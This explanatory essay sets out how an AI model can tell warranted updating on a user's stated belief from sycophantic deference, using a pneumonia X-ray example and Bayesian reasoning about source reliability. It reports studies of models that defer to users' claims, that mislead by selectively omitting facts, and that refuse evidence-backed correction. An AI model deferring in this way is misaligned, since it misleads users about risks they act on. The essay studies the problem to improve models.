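# When a User's Stated Belief Should Change an AI Model's Answer

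## The question and the terms needed to answer it

People who ask an AI language model a question, using a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, often add what they think the answer is. The model's answer then tends to move towards theirs. Researchers call the unjustified part of that shift sycophancy. They trace some of it to training that rewards a model for answers people approve of, and they have tried several ways of suppressing it. But a user's opinion can also be good evidence, and then the answer should move by an amount that depends on what information the user has that the model lacks.

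Suppose a model reads a chest X-ray and, from the image alone, estimates a 30% chance of pneumonia. The user then writes, "I think it is pneumonia." This user could be any of three different people, each of whom has made their position clear earlier in the conversation.

Suppose a model has estimated the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a user then says they think the patient has pneumonia. If the user is a doctor who has listened to the patient's chest and taken the patient's temperature, the model should raise its estimate, because the X-ray shows neither. If the user is the patient, who is frightened and guessing, the estimate should stay the same. He would have written the same words with a heavy cold, so they are almost no evidence about his lungs. If the user is a relative repeating the model's earlier statement that pneumonia was possible, raising the estimate would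 mean counting the same X-ray twice.

The model should adjust its answer for the doctor but hold firm with the patient and the relative. Always holding firm would ignore what the doctor knows, and always adjusting would mean giving in to the other two.

Existing models come close to following these two rules. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim to factual questions and measured how often models adopted it. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and on those the claim pointed to the right answer. There, Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when the user made it, and only 27% of the time when it came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks far better only if we consider the user's claims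 alone. Training can also make models too resistant to correction. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to withstand pushback and often found them worse afterwards at accepting a correction that came with evidence.

The companies' own rules allow a model to treat the doctor differently but give little detail on how. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks that the facts in an answer not vary with the phrasing of the question, and that the assistant not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" leaves the assistant free to change its stance for other reasons. Anthropic asks that Claude's uncertainty follow evidence and sound reasoning, and warns that Claude typically cannot verify who is writing. This matters in the example because the three messages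 are identical without the earlier conversation, so the model can only give one answer that suits the mix of people who might have sent them.

### What a message can carry

"I think it is pneumonia" is a bare opinion. Other messages contain other kinds of content, often several at once, and each kind bears on the answer differently.

| What the message carries | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
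| A new fact | "She is taking 28 breaths a minute." | The probability, by as much as the fact separates pneumonia from its alternatives |
| A reason | "Look behind the heart, where a shadow is easy to miss." | The probability, if a second look at the image bears the reason out |
| A bare opinion | "I think it is pneumonia." | The probability, by an amount that depends on who holds the opinion and why |
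| A wish | "Please tell me it isn't pneumonia." | The tone and emphasis of the answer, but not the probability |
| An instruction | "Draft the referral letter as if pneumonia were certain." | What the model writes, but not the probability |

Unlike a fact, a reason is something the model can check against the information it already has. If there is a shadow behind the heart, it doesn't matter whether a consultant or a frightened patient pointed it out. A bare opinion gives the model nothing to check, so how much it should count depends entirely on who holds it.

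Researchers disagree about whether a user's bare opinion should count as evidence. Ma and colleagues treat a pressure message, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", as adding no information. They contrast it with an evidence message, such as a reference note naming Max Bruch as the composer of a violin concerto that the model had credited to Tchaikovsky. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite premise, that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) accepts that a patient who changes her mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, but restricts its test to claims on which users are unlikely to know anything the model does not.

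Much of this disagreement probably comes from the questions each group chose. In one example from Ma and colleagues' paper, a stranger doubts a musician's occupation, which is very weak evidence for a model that has read most of what has been written on the subject. Atwell and colleagues used uncertain questions, such as how a half-finished negotiation will end, where another person's view may well add information. The view of someone who has just examined a patient may also add information.

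### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence supports. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% chance of pneumonia is odds of 3 to 7. The probability before the evidence arrives is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Between them stands the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Bayes at the Bedside*, a guide for clinicians who interpret blood markers, gives the rule in this form:

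posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose doctors in this position say "I think it is pneumonia" about 80 of every 100 patients who have it and 20 of every 100 who do not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 4 gives 12 to 7, so the doctor's statement should raise the model's probability from 30% to about 63%. If she had said that she did not think it was pneumonia, the ratio would be one quarter, the odds 3 to 28, and the posterior about 10%. The guessing patient is equally likely to write his sentence whether or not he has pneumonia, so his ratio is 1 and the model's probability should stay at 30%.

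The likelihood ratio of 4 is invented, but a single clinical fact can have a ratio close to that. Htun, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical features for diagnosis of pneumonia among adults in primary care setting*, pooled earlier studies and estimated a likelihood ratio of 3.47 for a breathing rate of 20 or more a minute, with an uncertainty range from 1.46 to 7.23. That fact would raise the chance of pneumonia from 30% to about 60%, or to between 38% and 76% across the range. The calculation also assumes that breathing rate and the look of the image vary independently among patients with the same true condition. If they don't, the 30% already reflects some of the information that the breathing rate provides.

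The rule can also be used in reverse to find how much weight a person gave a piece of evidence, by dividing their odds after seeing it by their odds before. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) did this with 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors. One scenario described a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and worsening breathlessness. The median practitioner put the probability of pneumonia at 80% before any X-ray and 95% after a positive one. Their odds therefore rose from 4:1 to 19:1, a likelihood ratio of 4.75, while the research literature supports a ratio of about 2.6. Their starting estimate was further off, because the literature put the probability before the X-ray at 25% to 42%, which makes their initial odds roughly five to twelve times too high.

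In the running example, we can therefore judge deference from a final answer of 63% only if we know that the model started at 30%. And if doctors believe this readily that a patient has pneumonia, they will also say "I think it is pneumonia" about many patients who do not have it, which lowers the sentence's likelihood ratio.

Taking the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, turns the multiplication into addition, so a likelihood ratio of 4 always adds 1.39 (in natural logarithms), whatever the starting odds. Botas and colleagues measure models on this scale because moving from 95% to 99% takes much more evidence than moving from 50% to 55%.

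None of this assumes that a language model applies Bayes' rule internally. Atwell and colleagues treat a model's "belief" as the probability it outputs when asked. Shapira and colleagues use the rule as a standard for judging a model's updates, since models often depart from it.

### Warranted updating and deference

Warranted updating means changing an answer by as much as the evidence in the user's message supports. Deference means any movement towards the user's view beyond that. One reply can contain both. If the model moves from 30% to 90% in response to the doctor's sentence, the rise to 63% is warranted and the rest is deference. The excess looks larger in odds than in percentages, because the model has multiplied its starting odds by 21 when the evidence supported multiplying them by 4. If the model moves to 63% in response to the guessing patient, the whole movement is deference,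 even though 63% would be the right answer to give the doctor.

A model can also update too little. If it moves only to 40% in response to the doctor, it has given her evidence too little weight, but it will still get full marks on a test that penalizes only deference.

Factual sycophancy is deference on a question of fact. It usually shows when a model endorses a false claim that it would otherwise reject, which is how Shapira and colleagues define it. But deference can also be partial. Botas and colleagues imagine an employee who is nearly certain that a deal will fail and tells a hopeful boss that it "might not work out but there is still hope". The employee has moved towards the boss's view without adopting it. A model that raises its estimate from 30% to 45% for the guessing patient does much the same, and a test that counts only reversed answers will miss it.

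### Why the outcome does not decide whether a change was warranted

If further tests show that the doctor's patient did not have pneumonia, the model was still right to move its estimate to 63%, because that estimate means 37 in every 100 such patients will not have it. A model that had jumped to 90% on the guessing patient's word would have been lucky if he did have pneumonia, and the same habit would mislead it with the next frightened patient.

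For this reason Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model answers. Credible evidence can support a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true, so judging the model by whether its answer was correct would hold it responsible for information it could not have used. Support counts only if the model has access to it, so if the doctor never mentions that she has examined anyone, a jump to 63% is not warranted, even if she has good reasons she didn't share.

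Outcomes can still show whether a model's probabilities are accurate, but only across many cases. If a model assigns pneumonia a 63% probability in a thousand cases and 900 of them turn out to be pneumonia, its probabilities are too low.

Many experiments don't separate how well a user's message supports an answer from whether that answer is correct. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the evidence message always supports the right answer and the pressure message always pushes a wrong one. This makes scoring simple, but it leaves out credible sources that mislead and groundless guesses that turn out to be right. Atwell and colleagues object to the usual measures on similar grounds. Counting changed answers can mistake a rational update for sycophancy, and measuring lost accuracy detects only the changes that made answers worse.

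Atwell and colleagues also expected that sycophancy would sometimes make a model's answers look more rational, and they set out to test this. Suppose a model habitually gives evidence too little weight, so that the doctor's sentence alone would raise its estimate only to 45%. A general tendency to agree with the user might raise it the rest of the way to 63%. They call this being right for the wrong reason. The fault becomes apparent when the guessing patient writes the same sentence and the model still moves towards the user's view.

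### How "sycophancy" came to cover so much

In ordinary English, sycophancy means insincere flattery for gain. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that this meaning assumes a person with motives. AI researchers have mostly dropped that assumption and use the word for a pattern in a model's output. Early studies looked at agreement with a user's stated position on questions that had a known answer. Later ones added moral support, softened criticism and praise. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the fault as "overly flattering or agreeable", which is different from getting a fact wrong.

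*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether these concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether the model expresses them openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four papers cover open agreement with a user's error on a checkable matter, 30 cover open agreement with opinions and values, and only 12 cover open praise of the user's abilities or work, with some papers counted more than once. The paper also reports a survey of 106 experts, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed widely about which behaviours count as sycophancy. This confusion affects how models are ranked. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of resistance to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on a benchmark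 of social validation.

The pneumonia question has a checkable answer, but questions of judgement, such as how a negotiation will end, also raise the problem of how much weight to give a user's view. Flattery, such as inflated feedback and excessive validation, is a different subject. Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside models that it might share with factual sycophancy and found no consistent evidence of one.

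## What a user's wishes may rightly change

The guessing patient's opinion leaves the model's estimate at 30%, but what he wants can still change the advice he gets. Good advice depends on how likely pneumonia is and on how bad each kind of mistake would be for him. The model should use evidence to judge the likelihood, but how bad a mistake would be depends on his wishes and values, which he usually knows better than the model does.

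### The decision threshold

Suppose he has to choose between seeing a doctor today and waiting a few days. If he goes and his lungs are clear, that is a false alarm, and it costs him an afternoon and perhaps a course of antibiotics he didn't need. If he waits and has pneumonia, that is a miss, and he starts treatment late. Let p be the probability of pneumonia. Going is a mistake only if he does not have it, so the expected cost of going is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of waiting is p times the cost of a miss. He should go when waiting has the higher expected cost, which happens when

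p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives it in this form for language models, but the idea is much older in medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) has two thresholds, because a doctor can also order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test if it is between the two, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one.

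Suppose two users send the same X-ray, and the model should tell both that the chance of pneumonia is 30%. The first user leaves tomorrow for a place with no hospital, so for her a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold for seeking care is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Seeking care has an expected harm of 0.7 and waiting 2.7, so the model should advise her to seek care. The second user thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which puts his threshold at 50%. For him, seeking care still has an expected harm of 0.7, but waiting has only 0.3, so he should wait. If a doctor who has examined him then says she thinks it is pneumonia, and the estimate rises to 63%, he should seek care too, even though his values haven't changed.

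Some messages change both the probability of a condition and the harm of missing it. A user who mentions a weak immune system is more likely to have pneumonia, and a missed diagnosis would do that user more harm.

For a given risk, whether to act depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) states the rule in odds, saying that a radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At odds of 3 to 7, anyone for whom a miss is more than two and a third times as bad as a false alarm should act. Few people think in such ratios, but many can say at what risk they would act, which gives the ratio. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man would accept a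 prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, which means he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes why patients accept a biopsy at different levels of cancer risk. One with school-age children may want any lethal cancer found early and accept a biopsy at a low risk, while another who dislikes invasive procedures may accept one only at a higher risk. But given the harm of missing a high-grade cancer, Vickers and his colleagues would consider it unreasonable for anyone to demand a risk above 20% before agreeing to a biopsy. An AI model can likewise tell a user that his threshold is unusual, and why, without changing the probability it reports.

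The simple formula assumes that correct decisions involve no harm. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) includes that harm for ovarian cancer. It sets the harm of a missed cancer at 95 and of a detected one at 15, since some patients die or suffer badly even when doctors find the disease. Detection therefore prevents a harm of 80. The harm of an unneeded operation is 5, so the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%. The "cost of a miss" in the formula should be the extra harm from not acting, which here is 80.

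### Telling cases apart and saying "yes"

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements based on noisy evidence, contains a similar division. Heeger, in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two equally well-trained doctors looking for a tumour on the same CT scan. One thinks that missing an early diagnosis could be fatal, and says "yes" on slight evidence. The other thinks unnecessary surgery is very bad, and says "no" more often. They have the same information but different criteria, meaning that they require different amounts of evidence before saying "yes". Older writers called the choice of criterion "response bias", but *Modeling the binary Task* criticises that name because the choice can come from rationally weighing benefits and drawbacks.

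Reader studies describe performance with two proportions. Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease to whom the reader says "yes". Specificity is the proportion of patients without it to whom the reader says "no". (Psychologists often use "sensitivity" for the ability to tell the two groups apart, which is a different quantity.) Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, as Wynants and colleagues show with one statistical model for ovarian cancer:

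| Decision threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |

The model's risk estimates are the same in every row. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the estimates separate the two groups, regardless of the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Another measure, d′ ("d-prime"), divides the distance between the two groups' average evidence by the spread within each group.

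If radiologists find more cancers after seeing patients' histories, as they might in a study such as Elmore's on mammograms, they may have become better at telling which patients have cancer, or they may only be saying "yes" more often. Sensitivity alone can't show which happened, because it rises in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists for a probability and, separately, for a decision about follow-up, which lets them estimate how each radiologist weighs missing a disease against ordering unnecessary follow-up.

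Greater readiness to say "yes" to an image may, however, come from a higher prior probability rather than from wishes or values. Suppose a radiologist thinks a missed case and a false alarm equally bad and works where one patient in ten has pneumonia. An image must then be more than nine times as probable with pneumonia as without it to bring the chance of pneumonia above 50%. In a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, any ratio above 1 is enough, so the radiologist should say "yes" to more of the same images there. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how language models respond to a stated base rate, meaning how common something is. Models that had only the initial training on text shifted 6% to 51% as far as the benchmark. After further training, some shifted further than the benchmark. So when a user's message makes a model readier to say "yes", one still has to check whether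 the message gave a reason to expect more cases.

### Whether models keep the two apart

A model could persuade the woman who is leaving tomorrow to see a doctor by falsely telling her that the chance is 60%. The advice would be right, but she might repeat the number to someone whose threshold is 50%.

Yamin and Fernandes's group tested small models for errors of this kind. They described a case, such as a student who had failed several courses, and asked how likely the student was to drop out. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same facts and added a penalty for each possible mistake. The models changed their probabilities when they saw the penalties, and they also chose actions that their stated probabilities did not support. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probability and choose the action it implied, which made their decisions substantially more coherent.

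Larger models can often follow a user's priorities when someone states them. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, re-examined a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had recognised only 48% of medical emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of other cases to hospital. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, was good at ranking cases by urgency, and the models in the comparison had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from the threshold for sending a case to hospital. The threshold doesn't explain all of it, because even at the same false-alarm rate the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's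 probabilities would have allowed.

The result does not carry over to every task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer hard questions or abstain, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even when their stated confidence made abstaining the better choice. Their confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose, which the paper counts as a lack of cost-awareness. But a penalty is not evidence about whether an answer is right, so the models' mistake was in choosing to answer, not in keeping their confidence the same.

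*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single small model to follow such instructions. As the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to about 81%. A user who wants fewer guesses can therefore change how often the model answers without changing the answers themselves.

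### Hard cases

**The user's own experience and aims.** When a user says his chest hurts, his word is nearly decisive, because people seldom report pain they don't have and the model has no better source. If he says the pain comes from his lungs, he is making a claim about its cause and could be wrong, since a pulled muscle can feel much the same. Similarly, he knows that he likes a composer, but he can only predict whether he will enjoy tonight's concert, and even a well-informed prediction can be wrong.

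The user also decides how much he minds a wasted afternoon. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' valuations tend to differ from patients' and that the patients' matter more. But a preference can depend on a factual mistake. If he refuses antibiotics because he thinks they are addictive, the model should correct the mistake and ask again. His authority also covers only the burdens that fall on him. Where waiting lists are long, an unnecessary referral delays someone else's treatment too.

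**Moral and aesthetic questions.** Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true in the way factual claims can, but a model can avoid deferring to users without settling that. Suppose the relative asks whether it would be wrong to hide the diagnosis from the patient, and says she thinks hiding it would be kind. Part of her question is factual, such as whether he would want to know, and she may have real evidence about that. She may also offer a moral argument the model had overlooked, and the model can change its view because of it. If she only states her view, the model should give her the same account of the considerations as it would give a relative who thinks the opposite. With a poem, the model can take the writer's word that he likes it, but not that a magazine will accept it.

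**Fiction and role-play.** A user may ask for a story in which honey cures pneumonia. Writing it is not deference, because the story is not meant as a claim about medicine. If the user then asks whether honey would really work, the model should answer from the evidence, however long the role-play has lasted.

**Instructions with a false premise.** In an example from Botas and colleagues, a user preparing for a debate wants talking points in favour of school uniforms, and the model can write them. In another, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. If the model thinks the doctor has misread the symptoms, it should say so, because someone will act on the report. It can still write a report that the evidence supports. Similarly, if a user asks for a referral letter that treats pneumonia as certain and the model puts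 the probability at 30%, it can write "possible pneumonia" and explain the change, unless the letter is for a training exercise and no one will rely on it. Models find it harder to question an assumption in a task than to correct a claim in conversation. All 18 that Botas and colleagues tested went along with users' assumptions more readily when given a task.

**A wish that is also evidence.** People often hope for what they have reason to expect. A student who hopes for a top mark has probably worked for it, so her hope slightly raises the chance that she will get one. Fear can also be evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of every 100 patients with pneumonia write "Please tell me it isn't pneumonia", compared with 20 of every 100 patients without it, because sicker patients worry more. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise an initial 30% estimate of the chance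 of pneumonia to about 39%. The plea is evidence against what the patient hopes to hear, so a model that tried to please him would lower its estimate when it should raise it. If he has already described the symptoms that worry him, his plea may add nothing.

### Choosing what to mention

Facts and values are hardest to separate when a model selects what to leave out. If an X-ray leaves a 1% chance of lung cancer, whether the reply should mention it depends on how bad it would be for the user not to know, which is a value judgement. Philosophers of science make a related argument, known as the problem of inductive risk, that the amount of evidence needed before asserting something outright depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Yamin and colleagues make a similar point about recommendations in their triage study. A model with no stated priorities still trades one kind of error against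 the other, and the trade-off varied widely between models and settings.

A model's choice of which facts to report can also hide its deference to the user. If the patient hopes for good news, a model could list only the reassuring features of the image. Every sentence would be true, but he might come away thinking that the chance of pneumonia was 10%.

A user's wishes may influence what the model chooses to mention. He may want every detail, or only to know what to do today. But his wishes should not change the probability the model conveys on the question he asked. One can test this by giving the same image to two users who hope for opposite results, then asking other people what chance of pneumonia each of the model's replies conveys. The replies may differ in length, order and tone, but readers should put the chance at about 30% in both.

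Stating the probability helps because, as Wynants and colleagues argue, a well-calibrated risk lets patients set their own thresholds. Yamin and Fernandes's group go further and train models to withhold a decision when they haven't been told how bad one of the outcomes would be, while still reporting the probability and naming what is missing. That is too strict for a frightened patient at midnight. "See a doctor today, unless a wasted visit would be a serious problem for you" gives him a default and shows the value judgement behind it.

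Values still affect the estimate in one way, by influencing how long the model studies the image before settling on 30%. Someone for whom a miss would be a disaster has good reason to want a longer look, but the search shouldn't be one-sided. If the model keeps looking whenever the image suggests pneumonia and stops as soon as it finds something reassuring, it has let the patient's hope change the probability.

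## How much a bare statement of belief is worth as evidence

A stated belief is evidence in much the same way as a medical test result. The likelihood ratio of "I think it is pneumonia" is the speaker's hit rate (how often they say it about patients who have pneumonia) divided by their false-alarm rate (how often they say it about patients who don't). Both rates also depend on how readily the speaker volunteers an opinion, because staying quiet counts as not saying it.

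So far the guessing patient's sentence has had a ratio of exactly 1. Many patients can guess slightly better than chance, because pneumonia usually feels worse than a cold. Suppose, again using invented figures, that patients like him write the sentence 55% of the time if they have pneumonia and 45% of the time if they don't. The third speaker in the table is a father who says it about nearly every cough.

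| Speaker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who has examined the patient | 80% | 20% | 4 | 63% |
| Patient with a vague feeling | 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 34% |
| Father who says it regardless | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |

The father has the highest hit rate of the three, but his opinion is worthless as evidence because he would say the same about a child with a cold. People find it hard to ignore such opinions. In the experiments in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose between two colours after seeing which colour each of several sources indicated. Some sources were labelled 50% reliable, which is no better than a coin toss, yet participants still chose a colour more often when those sources indicated it.

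### A speaker who may or may not be reliable

Nobody has measured the hit rate of a stranger in a chat. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, proposed a simple way to reason about a source of unknown quality. They designed the model for scientific instruments, but philosophers and psychologists now apply it to people. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or a "randomizer" that says "yes" at a fixed rate *a* whatever the truth is. The hearer's probability that the source is reliable is ρ.

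If the patient has pneumonia, the sentence could come from a reliable speaker, with probability ρ, or from an unreliable one who happens to say it, with probability (1 − ρ)*a*. If the patient doesn't have pneumonia, only an unreliable speaker would say it, so the probability is just (1 − ρ)*a*. Dividing one by the other gives

likelihood ratio = 1 + ρ ÷ [(1 − ρ)*a*]

A statement of belief is stronger evidence when people who don't know the answer seldom make it. When ρ and *a* are both 50%, the ratio is 3, which raises the chance of pneumonia from 30% to 56%. If ρ stays at 50% but unreliable speakers say "pneumonia" only 10% of the time, the ratio is 11 and the chance rises to about 82%.

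No real person is either infallible or random, but the formula can still describe a single statement from any speaker who does better than chance. ρ equals the speaker's hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. With *a* at 50%, setting ρ to 60% gives exactly the doctor's rates of 80% and 20%, and setting it to 10% gives the patient's 55% and 45%.

An AI model should discount a fact that a user reports, just as it would a diagnosis, if it doubts the person reporting it. Suppose three quarters of patients with pneumonia have a certain sign, and one quarter of patients without it do. If the model observed the sign directly, the ratio would be 3. If it hears about the sign from a speaker for whom ρ and *a* are both 50%, the ratio is 1.67, and its estimate of the probability of pneumonia rises from 30% to 42%.

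### What a claim shows about the speaker

A statement is also evidence about the person who makes it. If *h* is the probability of the claim before anyone makes it, the new probability that the speaker is reliable is

new ρ = *h*ρ ÷ [*h*ρ + (1 − ρ)*a*]

If ρ and *a* are both 50% for a speaker and the prior probability of pneumonia is 30%, then when the speaker says "I think it is pneumonia", the chance that they are reliable falls from 50% to 37.5%. The AI model should become more confident of pneumonia but less confident in the speaker.

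Trust in the user falls much further when the claim is improbable. Suppose the AI model thinks there is a 1% chance that the illness is psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds. It asks the user whether it could be that, and the user says they think so. Imagine 10,000 such conversations, half of them with reliable users. The 5,000 reliable users say "yes" only in the 50 cases where it is true. The 5,000 unreliable users say "yes" 2,500 times and are right in 25 of those cases. Of the 2,550 users who say "yes", 75 (about 3%) have psittacosis, and only 50 (about 2%) are reliable.

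The user's belief would be stronger evidence if they had brought up psittacosis unprompted. An unreliable speaker might agree with half of the suggestions put to them, but would rarely name psittacosis when there are hundreds of diseases to choose from. If they would name it 1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 101, the chance of psittacosis rises to about 50%, and trust in the speaker stays at 50%. Trust falls only when the claim's prior probability is lower than the rate at which an unreliable speaker would make it.

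Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove a more general result. Someone who completely trusts the stated accuracy of a source considers only the ratio between the two rates, so a statement with rates of 80% and 20% counts as much as one with rates of 0.8% and 0.2%. Noor and Yang drop that property and keep the other standard features of Bayesian updating. The hearer then averages the stated rates with those of an alternative source, weighting the stated rates by how much she trusts them. Suppose she trusts them 90%, and otherwise thinks the speaker would say the sentence 10% of the time whether or not it is true. The ratio is then 3.8 for the common statement but only 1.5 for the rare one. In Noor and Yang's example, a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, which is so unusual that the recipient suspects a scam.

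They also show that a form of confirmation bias follows from this. A message that fits what the hearer already expects can raise her trust in its source, so she gives the message more weight. An AI model that gives little weight to a surprising claim is therefore not necessarily being stubborn.

Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive report from the same source sometimes lowers the probability of the hypothesis, even when the two reports support each other. Suppose an anxious patient has a 20% chance of being reliable, and otherwise says "yes" to 90% of questions about symptoms, whether or not he has them. Each symptom occurs in 30% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it. His first "yes" raises the probability of pneumonia from 30% to 31.1%, but his second lowers it to 30.5%, because it makes it more likely that his answers don't depend on his symptoms.

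### Speakers who are wrong more often than right

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the least reliable speaker's statements have no connection with the truth. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) describes a computer simulation that also allows for systematic liars. The hearer assigns a probability to every possible accuracy, from 0% (the speaker always says the opposite of the truth) through 50% (the speaker answers at random) to 100%. Her trust in the speaker, *t*, is the average accuracy weighted by these probabilities, and the likelihood ratio of a statement is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

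If trust is two thirds, "I think it is pneumonia" has a ratio of 2 and raises the estimate from 30% to 46%. If trust is one quarter, the ratio is one third, and the same sentence lowers the estimate from 30% to 12.5%. In one of Olsson's simulated networks, Mycroft tells his brother Sherlock Holmes that a claim is false. Sherlock's trust in Mycroft is only 0.189, so Sherlock's belief in the claim rises from 52% to 82%.

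The two models can agree closely even when their figures look very different, as they do on the psittacosis claim. If the hearer begins with trust of two thirds, spread over the possible accuracies in the way simulations commonly assume, the claim lowers her trust to 50.5% and raises the chance of psittacosis from 1% to 2%. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the chance that the speaker is reliable fell to 2%. A speaker like this who otherwise answers yes-or-no questions at random is right 51% of the time. In both models, the hearer should now treat this speaker's answers almost like coin tosses.

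The models differ more when a speaker says "yes" and later says "no" about the same patient. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, this contradiction proves that the speaker is a randomizer, so both statements lose all their value as evidence and the estimate returns to 30%. In Olsson's model, a fairly accurate speaker can make a mistake, which is closer to real life. But a hearer who can recognise liars can also mistake an honest person for a liar, especially if her own beliefs are wrong.

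### Learning whom to trust without learning the answer

Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, distinguish two ways a hearer can judge how reliable a speaker is. The hearer can compare the speaker's past statements with what turned out to be true, as researchers do when they check pregnancy tests against actual pregnancies. Or the hearer can compare the statements with their own current beliefs and trust the speaker more when the two match. An AI model in a chat rarely learns whether a user's statements turned out to be true, so often only the second method is available.

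People use the second method too. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that participants changed their view of a speaker's reliability based on how expected the speaker's claim was, and gave more weight to claims from speakers they considered more reliable.

Simulations suggest that a hearer gains little by updating its trust in a source based on what the source says. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, gave simulated hearers ten statements from a single source about whether a claim was true. One hearer updated its trust in the source using Bovens and Hartmann's model, and another used Olsson's. A third kept its trust fixed at 66%, and a fourth was given the source's true accuracy. The researchers varied that accuracy from 0% to 100% and ran each condition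 1,000 times. They scored each hearer by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

When the hearers started with a 50% belief in the claim, the two that updated their trust in the source performed almost identically, and about as well as the one that kept its trust fixed. None could deal with a systematic liar, although Olsson's model can represent one. A hearer who starts out mildly trusting can judge the source only by the consistency of its statements, and so can't tell a consistent liar from a consistent truth-teller.

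Merdes and colleagues then gave the hearers information on how often claims of this kind were true. This helped the Olsson hearer recognise liars, particularly when such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, but it still made large errors in many conditions. When the source was accurate and such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, it did worse than it had without the extra information, because it gave its prior expectation so much weight that it almost ignored what the source said.

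Groups can make the problem worse. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 people who gathered their own evidence and talked to one another. People who updated their trust in one another approached the truth faster at first, but when the evidence was 66% accurate, those with fixed trust later overtook them. Some networks split into lasting camps because members came to treat people who disagreed with them as reliably wrong.

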